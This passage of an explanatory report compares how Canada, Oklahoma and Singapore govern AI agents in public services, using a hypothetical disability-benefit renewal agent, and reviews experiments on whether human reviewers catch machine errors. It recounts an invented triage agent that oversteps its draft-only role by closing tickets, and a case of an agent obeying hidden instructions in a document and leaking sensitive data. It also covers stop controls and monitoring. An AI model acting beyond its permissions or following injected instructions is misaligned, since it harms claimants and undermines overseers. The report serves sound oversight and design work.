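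The department must publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. Under the 2023 rules, it could instead describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal, but the proposal removed that option. The 2023 rules also did not require a department to tell clients about a Level I system, while the proposal called for a plain-language notice at every level, through every channel that clients use. At the higher levels, the notice must also direct clients to the published explanation.

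That general explanation covers the system's role, the data it uses and the criteria it applies. From Level II upwards, a client who is refused a benefit must also be told the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. This would help a claimant whose agent-written letter went to an old address, provided the explanation reached her and mentioned the unanswered letter.

The two points around the mitigation threshold therefore determine how much human review her case must get. At Level III, an officer must review the agent's recommendation for accuracy and appropriateness and make the final decision. At Level II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the agent, but nobody has to look at her case before her payment stops. One extra mitigation point, perhaps for a published data procedure, could remove the requirement for an officer's decision. Even then,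 the agency can and should require human approval for terminations.

The level also applies to the whole system. At Level III, an officer must decide every renewal, even when the agent proposes to keep paying the claimant. Requiring approval only for reductions and terminations, as suggested in the Australian section, would use the officer's time better, but the Directive's levels do not distinguish these decisions from other renewals.

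One change in the 2024 proposal would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. This responds to a failure seen in Robodebt, where the department carried on even though a tribunal kept rejecting debts. If twenty officers each overruled the renewal agent about a wrong address, the records would give the agency a reason to fix the address check for everyone.

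### Rights over purchased systems

The 2023 version of the Directive sets conditions for proprietary software, which a company owns and licenses to the government. The department must receive and safeguard every released version. The government must keep the right to access and test the system, including its proprietary components, when necessary for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case. It must also be able to authorise outsiders to review and audit those components, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

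In 2024, the government proposed keeping the rights to access, testing and outside audit. It also proposed extending the duty to safeguard released versions to all software components, including those it develops itself, and dropping a requirement to publish source code it owns.

These duties fall on departments, so they bind a supplier only if the department puts them in the contract. Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's briefing on an earlier version, therefore warns service providers that they must deliver a copy of proprietary software and allow testing and outside audits. If the benefits agency contracts only with an integrator, it will also need a clause that passes these terms on to the model's supplier to get the same rights over the model.

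Such a flow-down may be hard to obtain. The conditions suit software that a department installs on its own machines, but many agents use a model that runs on its maker's servers, and a large model maker is unlikely to hand over a copy. A workable substitute might be a promise to keep each version available for testing for as long as a claimant can appeal, because an audit log that names the version used in her case is of limited use if nobody can run that version again.

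The access right is also tied to particular events, such as an audit or a court case, so it does not clearly entitle an officer to read the logs every morning, which she would need to do to notice forty stopped payments. The agency should negotiate routine access separately.

Under the Government of Canada's guidance on scope, a department must complete a new impact assessment after a significant change to a system, such as an upgrade to its analytical capabilities, but not after routine maintenance or after retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works. When a model maker releases a new version, the agency can only find out which kind of change it is by testing it. The contract therefore needs to give the agency advance notice and enough time to test the new version before it handles real claims.

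### Bounded autonomy and recoverability

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends agents mainly for tightly limited internal work, in which public servants make the final decisions and authorise any consequential action. The guide is undated. It probably appeared after 24 June 2025, because the government's timeline of AI measures does not list it and has no entry after that date.

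The guide illustrates four grades of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. An assistive system suggests times, and a semi-autonomous one drafts an invitation for a person to approve. A highly autonomous agent sends the invitation and tells the user. At the top grade, the agent also watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. These grades measure how much an agent does by itself, while the Directive's four impact levels measure how much harm an automated decision could cause. An agent that only assists an officer could therefore have a high impact level.

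Bounded autonomy means giving an agent narrow, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope. The guide recommends giving agents read-only access by default and adding permission to edit or send only for the step that needs it. Users should see a plain list of what the agent can and cannot do and a label such as "draft only". Each agent should have its own identity in the department's systems and limits on how fast it can act, so that one mistake is not repeated in a thousand letters. A named person remains accountable, and the department should pause the agent if that person leaves without a successor.

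Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly return the affected systems to a safe state. The stop control should sit outside the agent, and the agent should not be able to alter the log of its actions. The government suggests measuring how long it takes to pause the agent and to fix the damage, and how many cases were affected. Where staff cannot fully undo an action, the department should get a legal review of whether to use an agent at all.

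To recover from an error by the renewal agent, the agency would need to find every claimant affected, restore their payments, pay what it owes them and withdraw any letters that said their awards had ended. Staff should practise this before launch so that forty claimants are not left without money while someone works out the procedure.

### When an agent's action needs confirmation

Under the guide, departments should build in a review or confirmation step for any agent action that changes the state of a system, such as sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record. They can leave it out only if the expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. Adding a tag to a file would usually qualify for this exception, but stopping a disability payment would not.

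The rule also applies to the letter asking for a missing document, which can't be recalled once sent and starts the 28-day period. An officer who had to confirm the request before it was sent might notice the newer address on the hospital letter. At Level III, the Directive would guarantee the claimant only that an officer makes the final decision.

Because more confirmation steps mean more work, the Government of Canada advises departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and how they will staff it, allowing for fatigue, which a later section examines through experiments. Suppose that each week the renewal agent submits 300 letters for approval and proposes 60 reductions or terminations. At three minutes per letter and thirty minutes per proposal, checking them takes 45 hours, more than a full-time officer's week. The agency would have to count this time before it claimed any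 savings, and would need extra staff for leave and busy periods.

The officers must also stay capable of doing the work. The guide warns that people who hand decisions to agents may lose their skills and become slower to notice mistakes. It suggests that human experts sometimes do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. For renewals, an officer could assess a random file without seeing the agent's proposal, which would test both the officer's judgement and the agent's.

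### The triage agent that closed tickets

The guide illustrates these ideas with an invented service agent that drafts replies and routes cases. Its designers intend it only to draft, but during a surge in demand it begins closing tickets, because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients receive incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases.

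In the better version of the story, the agent cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff can stop the agent with one click and reopen tickets using a tested procedure, so they correct the problem quickly.

The better version is not quite consistent, since the agent cannot change a ticket's status but still causes closures during the surge. Most likely, the team blocked the obvious command but missed a side effect of another one. If so, bounded autonomy failed and recoverability limited the damage, which is a good argument for having both. But the case is invented, so it is not evidence that a real team would notice so quickly.

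The same thing could happen with renewals. The benefits agency might block the agent from stopping payments but let it record that a claimant has not replied. If the old payment system automatically suspends anyone with that entry, the agent can stop the claimant's payments without using the payment command. Testers would need to follow each permitted action through every connected system to find this problem.

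In another case in the guide, an agent follows hidden instructions in a document and exposes sensitive information. The renewal agent faces the same risk because it reads letters from claimants and doctors. The government advises departments to treat such text only as material to analyse, and to limit what the agent can do in case it follows hidden instructions anyway.

### A binding rule about decisions, advice about actions

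The Directive and the guide both cover the renewal agent, since even an agent that only recommends needs an impact assessment. But the Directive is organised around decisions, while an agent can do harm through the actions it takes before a decision. The guide contains the most specific protections against that harm, including confirmation of each state-changing action, an external stop control and a staffing plan. A department that ignored these protections would not necessarily breach the Directive.

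The gap is wider for agents that play no part in an administrative decision. An agent that rearranged a department's internal records could destroy evidence that an officer later needed, yet it might not require an impact assessment. General rules on security, privacy and record-keeping would still apply. A department that wants firmer protection can put the guide's confirmation rule into its contracts and operating procedures, which would make the rule binding on the supplier and staff.

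The 2023 version of the Directive allows the Treasury Board to respond to breaches with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed deleting that passage only because a broader policy already covered such consequences.

### Evidence on compliance

The government publishes completed assessments on its Open Government Portal, separately from the public AI register mentioned in the section on the United Kingdom. Veterans Affairs Canada (2024) published one for automation that supports disability benefit decisions and closely resembles the renewal agent. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (2025) published another for a system that helps assess applications to extend study permits.

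There appears to be no official count of published assessments or of the systems that should have one, so a compliance rate cannot be calculated. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have considered compliance a problem, because one goal of its fourth review was to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary of departments' reports. The current tool's instructions refer to two reporting duties where the 2023 Directive had one, so at least part of this proposal seems to have been adopted.

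Published assessments give outsiders a limited way to check a department's judgement. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload received 30 risk points and a Level I rating. Under the rules at the time, it therefore needed no peer review or notice to clients. Readers can question individual answers but would need access to the system to test many of them.

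Scores are also hard to compare over time. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that officials have repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, and regard the assessment as a work in progress. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 30 points from that edition is not equivalent to the same score today.

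A more basic criticism is that a questionnaire may be too weak for advanced AI. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It compared the precautions needed to those in aviation and nuclear power.

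The government does not appear to have replied to AIGS Canada directly. Its 2025 amendments strengthened testing and monitoring, and the agent guide recommends continued monitoring after launch. This meets part of the criticism, but neither document requires a safety case. In the questionnaire, a department describes the criteria its system applies, so the benefits agency could state that the agent proposes ending an award after 28 days without a reply. A safety case would require the agency to provide evidence that 28 days of silence is a sound reason to propose ending an award.

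## Oklahoma: a statewide standard for what agents may do and who approves it

The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard*, which took effect on 30 July 2026, grades AI agents by how much they may do without a person and separately lists actions that need human approval. Canada's Directive instead grades systems by how much harm their decisions could cause. Oklahoma's standard applies to state agencies under the chief information officer (CIO), Dan Cronin, who also controls the state's technology purchases. An agency that uses an agent must also follow the general AI rules in the State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI in Oklahoma State Government Standard*.

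The agent standard is an administrative rule with no AI statute behind it, so the CIO's office can amend it at any time. Employees who break the standard can lose their jobs, but it gives claimants no right to complain or appeal. HB 3545, a 2026 bill, would have required human oversight of high-risk AI decisions by state agencies and annual reports to legislative leaders, according to a summary by Flipping (2026), who works on the Oklahoma House's fiscal staff. Ungovr, a site that tracks legislation, records that the bill passed its first chamber unanimously but had not become law when the legislature adjourned in May. KGOU's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that nearly all the state's AI bills stalled that session.

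### Six levels of autonomy

| Level | Name | What the agent may do | Who must approve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Observe | Search, summarise, classify or analyse information without changing any system | Agency business owner |
| 1 | Recommend | Draft content or propose next steps for a person to act on | Agency business owner |
| 2 | Prepare | Prepare forms, messages, records or transactions that take effect only after human approval | Business owner and technical owner |
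| 3 | Execute | Carry out approved actions within set rules, such as routing cases or scheduling meetings | Business owner, technical owner, agency executive and CIO |
| 4 | Orchestrate | Coordinate steps across several systems or processes with limited human interaction | As level 3 |
| 5 | Delegate | Create, supervise or give tasks to other agents with little or no human interaction | As level 3 |

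The CIO assigns the level based on the most autonomy the agent may exercise in any of its tasks. The supplier's description of its product does not determine the level. The CIO's office reviews every AI purchase, but the table requires the CIO's approval only at level 3 and above.

Most of the extra duties also start at level 3, where the agency must register the agent, monitor it continuously and analyse in writing how an attacker might misuse it. At level 5, the agency must also document which agents may call on which others, and with what authority.

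An agent's level is a poor guide to what is at stake in its work. An agent that schedules meetings by itself is at level 3 and needs the CIO's approval, but one that recommends ending disability awards is at level 1 and needs only a business owner's approval. Oklahoma deals with the stakes mainly through its list of actions that need human approval.

### The action authority envelope and the people responsible for it

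The action authority envelope is the approved statement of an agent's powers. It sets the agent's autonomy level, the types of action it may take, the business rules and thresholds it must follow, and the systems and data it may use. It also specifies when the agent must pass a case to a person and which actions need further approval. An official called the Authorized Agent Action Approver approves the envelope but need not approve each action within it unless a law, a policy or the envelope requires that.

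The envelope might allow the renewal agent to read files from the current renewal round and draft letters from three approved templates. It might also require the agent to send an officer any file with two different addresses. That rule would have protected the claimant who moved house, if someone had thought to include it before launch.

Every agent must have a business owner responsible for its purpose and human oversight, a technical owner responsible for its configuration and access, and an agency executive who accepts operational responsibility. Where applicable, the agency also names people to look after the data, monitor the logs, approve changes and intervene when something goes wrong. The intervention owner may pause the agent or reverse its actions. An officer who finds forty stopped payments needs this authority, so the benefits agency should treat the role as compulsory.

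The standard also requires an Agent Sponsor, who is accountable for the agent throughout its life. If the sponsor leaves and ownership becomes unclear, the agency must suspend the agent until someone takes over. The standard in one place defines the sponsor as the agent's "accountable business owner of record", which suggests the sponsor and the business owner will usually be the same person.

The standard holds the agency "solely responsible and accountable" for its agent, even after the CIO's review. Under another passage, using an agent does not relieve a supplier of responsibility either. To recover money from a supplier after an error, an agency should rely on a liability clause in its contract, not on this wording.

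### The internal registry

The CIO keeps a statewide registry of agents at level 3 and above. Each entry lists the agent's name, supplier, sponsor, technical owner, autonomy level, permitted actions, systems and data used, deployment date, and status (active, paused or deactivated). Agencies may not deploy an agent at these levels without an entry and must report changes within five business days.

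Agencies must suspend any agent that was already in use when the standard took effect if it does not comply within 90 days, by 28 October 2026. If an outside model had a serious fault, the registry would let the CIO find many of the affected agents quickly, but it would not list a level 2 agent that prepares benefit decisions for an officer to approve.

### Actions that need human approval

An agent at any level needs human approval before it makes or "materially influences" a legally binding decision, or affects enforcement, public safety, or someone's eligibility for benefits, services, licensing or employment. It also needs approval before it commits state funds, approves a payment, starts a procurement, changes an official record or sends a message outside government on the state's behalf. It must also get approval to create, change or disable user accounts, put code or settings into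 live systems, or use sensitive data beyond an approved purpose.

The standard does not make clear whether a person must approve each of these actions or can approve a whole class in advance. It lets agents perform "pre-approved actions" without individual approval, and its examples for level 3 include sending approved communications and updating approved records. An executive might therefore approve a template once and let the renewal agent send it to thousands of people.

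Under a separate, stricter list of prohibited uses, agents may not independently approve benefits, enforcement actions, licences, permits, payments, hiring decisions, disciplinary actions or procurement awards. This rules out blanket approval for renewals but leaves open whether it is allowed for letters. Since an unanswered letter can lead to an award ending, the benefits agency should require an officer to approve each letter.

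The words "materially influences" also extend the approval rule to agents that take no action. Suppose a level 0 agent summarises each claimant's medical file for the officer who decides. If the summary leaves out a hospital letter, the officer may wrongly end the award. The agent has influenced a binding decision, so it needs human approval even though the table requires only a business owner's consent to deploy it.

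It is less clear what this approval should involve. The rule adds nothing if the officer's signature on the final decision counts as approval, because she was going to sign anyway. But requiring someone to check every summary against the full file would lose much of the time saved. A workable policy would require the officer to open the main medical evidence before any reduction or termination, and the agency to check a sample of the other summaries. The standard does not define material influence, so agencies may reach different answers.

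### Identity, logs and automatic suspension

Each agent must have its own identity in the state's systems, traceable to its sponsor. It may not use a shared account or an employee's login. It should have only the permissions it needs, ideally through credentials that expire when a task ends.

Logs must record, where applicable, who started the task, what data the agent read, which tools it used, what it tried to do, what it did, and which actions people approved or refused. The agency must store the logs where the agent cannot alter them, in a form that reveals tampering. One suggested method is hash chaining, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

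The standard requires that an independent outsider be able to reconstruct and replay each consequential action taken by agents that handle benefits, payments or official records. Replay could be difficult, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. The standard also does not require suppliers to keep old model versions available, so the agency would need to add to its contract the promise suggested in the Canadian section.

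At level 3 and above, the platform must be able to suspend an agent automatically when it meets a defined trigger. The agency must also suspend the agent if continuous monitoring fails. An agent at any level should stop and call for a person when it encounters an undefined condition or its limits conflict. The benefits agency might set a trigger at fifteen proposed terminations in a night, when five would be normal. It would also need to decide what happens to letters already sent. If the agent stops while claimants are replying, someone has to read the replies before the claimants' 28 days run out.

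### What a purchase must include

Every contract for an agent must identify twelve matters. The examples show what each could mean for the renewal agent.

| The contract must identify | For the renewal agent |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy level | Level 2, with an officer approving each action before it takes effect |
| Model provider or providers | The company whose model reads the files |
| Third-party components | A bought-in tool that reads scanned letters |
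| Connections to tools and other software | Links to the case files and payment system |
| Data sources and where the data is kept | Which claimant records it reads, and in which country they are stored |
| Memory, retention and logging | How long the supplier keeps medical details |
| Security controls | Defences against instructions hidden in letters |
| Identity and access controls | The agent's own account, with no power to stop payments |
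| Human approval mechanisms | The screen on which officers approve letters |
| Monitoring and audit features | Alerts for unusual numbers of proposed terminations |
| Ability to pause, disable or revoke access | A stop control that agency staff can use |
| Supplier's duties on incidents, audits and compliance | What records it must hand over after an error, and how soon |

An outside supplier must also provide an agent system card describing the agent's capabilities, limitations, testing and known failure modes. The card goes into the agency's review record, which becomes part of the contract. If the card describes a test that never took place, the agency therefore has firmer grounds for complaint than a sales presentation would give it. But the standard sets no minimum for testing or detail, so a supplier could fill the card with general warnings. The section on the United Kingdom discusses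 how much suppliers disclose in practice. The review record also includes later audits and reviews, so the contract needs a way to add documents after signature.

The platform that hosts the agent must provide seven capabilities:

- telemetry, meaning live technical data about what the agent is doing, which the state can see
- fixed limits on the agent's actions
- enforcement of the state's policies when the agent calls outside services
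- ways to pass a case to a person
- automatic suspension
- agent identities based on recognised standards
- export of logs and configurations in usable formats

Fixed limits are more reliable than instructions in a prompt, which a model may misread. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, limits its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. This is the company's account of its own technology, but it shows how such limits could be enforced.

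Exporting logs protects the agency if it changes supplier or ends up in a dispute. Exporting the configuration helps too, because the agency may have spent months refining the agent's rules.

Much of the contract list requires only that the contract identify something. Because the standard sets no deadline for stopping an agent, a contract could identify a stop control that takes two days to work. The standard also does not require the supplier to pass its duties down to the model maker. It requires a new review before any change of model, so here too the agency needs a contractual right to advance notice. New York's standard clauses are more definite on some points. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) describes them as barring suppliers from training on state data, requiring 90 days' written notice before any deployment, and giving the state a right to demand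 independent audits.

Some of Oklahoma's statewide contracts, which many agencies can buy from, predate its AI terms. The state warns in its general AI standard that these older contracts may lack provisions on audits, data ownership or AI training on state data, and that the CIO's review does not add them. Before an agency switches on a new agent feature in software it already buys, it must get the supplier to agree to any missing provisions.

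### The renewal agent from application to approval

An Oklahoma agency that wanted to buy the renewal agent would first submit a request for AI review to the CIO, even if it planned to use an existing contract. Under purchase instructions from the Office of Management and Enterprise Services (OMES), a new technology purchase triggers security, architecture and CIO reviews. A supplier that stores state data also needs a security review to obtain an Authority to Operate, the state's permission to run its system. Staff cannot use a purchasing card to avoid these reviews.

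The agency would then write a description of the agent that covers its purpose and expected value, owners, data and tools, risks, level and permitted actions, including which actions need approval and which ones staff can reverse. It would also describe the logs and monitoring, how to escalate problems and how to stop the agent. The supplier would provide the system card.

The agent's likely level depends on whether it sends the letters itself. If it does, it is at least level 3, and possibly level 4 because it works across the case files, the letter system and the payment system. If an officer approves every letter and outcome, it fits level 2. The table below uses the cautious reading, in which a person approves each listed action.

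| Step | May the agent do it alone? |
| --- | --- |
| Read the file and find missing evidence | Yes, within its approved data |
| Compare the evidence with the rules and draft a proposal | Yes, but an officer must approve the outcome |
| Draft a letter asking for a document | Yes |
| Send the letter | No, because it is an external communication |
| Enter "no reply" in the official file | No, because it changes an official record |
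| Renew the award at the same rate | No, because agents may not approve benefits |
| Reduce or end the award | No, because it affects eligibility |
| Stop the payment | No, because it puts the loss of eligibility into effect |
| Send a difficult file to an officer's queue | Yes, if the agency seeks approval for level 3 |

The rule on favourable renewals is stricter than the compromise in the Australian section, under which the agent could renew awards by itself and an officer approved only reductions and terminations. It also takes more of officers' time. In the Canadian example, officers spent 45 hours a week checking 300 letters and 60 proposed reductions or terminations. If the agent also proposed 500 unchanged renewals a week, checking them at five minutes each would take almost 42 more hours. Officers would spend nearly half their checking time on these renewals and might have less attention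 left for claimants about to lose their income.

Another drawback of level 2 is that the agency need not register the agent with the CIO or monitor it continuously, because officers must approve everything the agent proposes. The officers are then the main safeguard, and a tired officer may approve a bad proposal. The agency would do better to adopt the level 3 monitoring rules voluntarily, and the platform has to support automatic suspension anyway.

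### Irreversible actions and the frequency of reviews

Oklahoma defines an action as irreversible if staff cannot use a documented rollback or remediation procedure to fully reverse its effects within a set recovery period. Agents may take such actions if a tested "rollback or remediation" capability is in place. Otherwise, a person must approve each action.

If the tested procedure could fully reverse an action's effects in time, the action would not be irreversible under the definition. The exception therefore applies only where the remedy is partial. The standard does not specify how good a partial remedy must be, so an apology and a corrected letter might qualify.

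The agency also chooses the recovery period. If staff need three days to restore a stopped payment, an agency might call the action irreversible with a one-day recovery period but reversible with a one-week period. Neither classification considers whether the claimant missed her rent, unless the agency counts that as an effect of the action.

The separate approval list fills this gap for stopped payments, but actions outside that list have less protection. Suppose the renewal agent permanently deletes scans it classifies as duplicates, and the agency does not count working copies as official records. A tested procedure for asking hospitals to resend letters could be enough to allow deletion without approval, even though some hospitals will no longer have the letters. A better rule would require approval for each action that could cause a person lasting harm, even if a partial remedy exists.

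The passages on review also differ. One says that the CIO "may" review agents at levels 0 to 2 annually and those at level 3 and above quarterly. Another says that all agents "shall be reviewed quarterly", without naming the reviewer. Perhaps agencies must review every agent quarterly, while the CIO checks those at levels 0 to 2 only once a year. That would reconcile the passages, but the standard should state it explicitly. For an agency with 20 agents at levels 0 to 2, the first schedule means 20 reviews a year and the second means 80.

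### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and published an expanded version in May. The framework is for any public or private organisation that deploys agents. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

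IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that can freely search any file but cannot change one has high autonomy and a small action-space. Oklahoma's levels partly combine the two, since level 4 differs from level 3 mainly in how many systems the agent coordinates, which is partly a measure of action-space. Separating them would help the benefits agency, because removing the agent's access to the payment system reduces risk however freely it reads files.

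Singapore's advice on irreversible actions is also simpler. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, and its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The recommendation still applies when a tested partial remedy exists.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business software company, set limits for each kind of task. Dayos scored its internal IT requests on how serious an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check the work. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates, and a mistaken password reset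 is much easier to fix than a wrongly stopped benefit. Still, the method suits renewals better than a single level for the whole agent, because the agency could set different controls for document searches, letters and terminations.

Oklahoma mostly specifies when approval is needed, while Singapore also advises on how to keep it effective. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, organisations can ask reviewers to write down their reasons. Organisations should also track how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very fast approvals may indicate rubber-stamping. Few overrides may also mean that the agent is usually right, so the benefits agency would need to compare the number of overrides with the errors found in a separate sample. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action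 by default.

### Who has the staff for these roles?

Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials, whose answers give some reason to doubt that Oklahoma's agencies can find people with the time and skills to fill the standard's roles. The officials said that few staff outside digital units had digital skills, and that workloads were often so high that new oversight tasks felt like a burden. Only one reported an AI-specific governance body with formal authority. Oklahoma's agencies may be better staffed, but the standard sets no minimum staffing or budget.

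The standard appears to allow the same manager to be business owner, sponsor and monitoring owner, and a small agency might arrange it that way. The manager who promised savings from the renewal agent would then also be checking whether it was ending too many awards. Giving the monitoring role to someone outside the project would be safer, even if that person did it only part-time.

In the interviews, some officials also described cutting back projects before compliance staff saw them. An Oklahoma agency might similarly design an agent for level 2 to avoid the additional approvals and monitoring at level 3. This would be useful if it removed unnecessary powers, but if officers approved hundreds of actions without reading them, the agent would effectively operate at level 3 without those safeguards. The CIO could detect this by checking approval times in the logs.

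Schmitz and colleagues found more success where specialists from different units worked together in project steering teams, and they recommend designing oversight screens with the non-technical staff who will use them. For renewals, officers could help choose what appears beside each proposed letter, and an experienced officer would probably ask for every address in the file.

The CIO's office classifies every agent, maintains the registry, approves agents at level 3 and above, and may review those agents each quarter. In a notice to agencies, Cronin names one person, Tai Phan, the state's chief AI and technology officer, as available to help with evaluation and security. The office may have other reviewers, but unless their number grows with the number of agents, reviews could become slow or superficial.

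### Early experience and criticism

The standard took effect only about ten weeks ago, and no published evaluation or detailed criticism of it appears to exist yet. Oklahoma had used agents in cybersecurity before the standard. Wood (2025), in *Agentic AI gives Oklahoma cyber ops a powerful but 'scary' tool*, reported that the state's security chief, Michael Toland, was giving them more freedom to make decisions.

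Security work may be an early test of the approval list. An agent that detects a stolen password at 3 a.m. could limit the damage by disabling the account immediately, but disabling an account needs human approval. If a person must approve each case, the state needs someone on duty all night. If advance approval is enough, the agent can act, but agencies can then rely on advance approval for letters to claimants too. The CIO could resolve this by allowing agents to take urgent protective actions that staff can easily reverse, provided a person checks them promptly afterwards.

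The lack of mandatory independent validation may be another weakness. Oklahoma's CIO or chief information security officer may demand it, but the standard does not require it at any level. For most agents, the evidence could come from the supplier and from the agency that wants to use the product. FedScoop's commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes three levels for federal AI agents, based on what an agent can reach and change. It would require an independent evaluation before an agent could alter important records, communicate externally without review or make decisions with legal consequences.

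Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how well the standard works. Oklahoma's registry is for audits, oversight and incident response, and the standard does not require the CIO to publish it. A claimant whose award ended could not use it to find out whether an agent had prepared the decision. Sofi found a similar gap in New York, where the public material on a Google-powered assistant for more than 100,000 state workers did not show whether the state's protective contract clauses applied to it.

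## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Canada's Directive and Oklahoma's standard both rely on an officer to stop a bad decision before it takes effect, and Robodebt went wrong partly because the government had removed the staff who checked the evidence. But human reviewers may still miss errors. The best-known reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, mentions this risk.

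Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when the renewal agent omits a newer address. She makes a commission error if she follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, for example by ending an award although a hospital letter in the file explains why the claimant did not reply. Some people do the opposite and ignore sound advice after seeing a system make a mistake, which is called algorithm aversion.

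### What oversight policies assume about reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen, including Canada's Directive, emphasise the discretion of the official who decides. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

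Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared these expectations with studies of how people use algorithms and found little support for them. An agency can get around a rule on solely automated decisions by adding a human signature. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the system, but they often do so badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

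Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He does not count the studies on each side or pool their results, so this is an expert's reading of the literature, not a measurement. He acknowledges one contrary evaluation, from Allegheny County.

### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

Call workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they could see the risk score described in the first section, but a fault made the software read some facts about families as zero, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls.

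The workers paid attention to the scores. Of the calls that belonged in the highest risk group, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But they noticed many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with an understated score, compared with 15% of the others.

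Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to reject a call in the highest risk group. They investigated 66% of all calls the screen placed in that group and 57% of those wrongly placed there. So they corrected some of these errors, but most of the wrongly flagged families still received a visit. At lower scores, the researchers saw no comparable sign that workers caught overestimates.

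A wrongly high score is the closer parallel to the renewal agent mistakenly proposing to end an award, because in both cases the machine recommends an intrusive action and a person has to reject it. The study is therefore less reassuring about wrongful terminations than its headline result suggests.

The study has other limits. The "true" score was only what the model would have calculated from correct data, and most of the wrong scores were close to it. The researchers could not vary the working conditions, so their explanations for the workers' success are informed guesses. Still, the study observed trained staff handling real allegations, which is rare in this field.

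### Recruiters and lenders who received biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether people correct a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

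Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias about nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some participants overrode the fair model to suit such preferences.

In a conference abstract on the study, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. If this counts every choice that matched the advice, it is slightly above the roughly 50% expected from picking at random, which suggests that many participants gave the advice only some weight.

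The payments also make the result harder to interpret, because participants could expect to earn more by following the discriminatory advice. Those in the hiring task earned more if their chosen applicant did well at adding numbers, and those in the lending task earned more if the borrower repaid more. On the researchers' data, the generic models predicted these outcomes more accurately than the fair models did (91.7% against 84.5% in lending). Real employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews and workshops participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A benefits officer whose manager counts closed cases may feel the same pressure.

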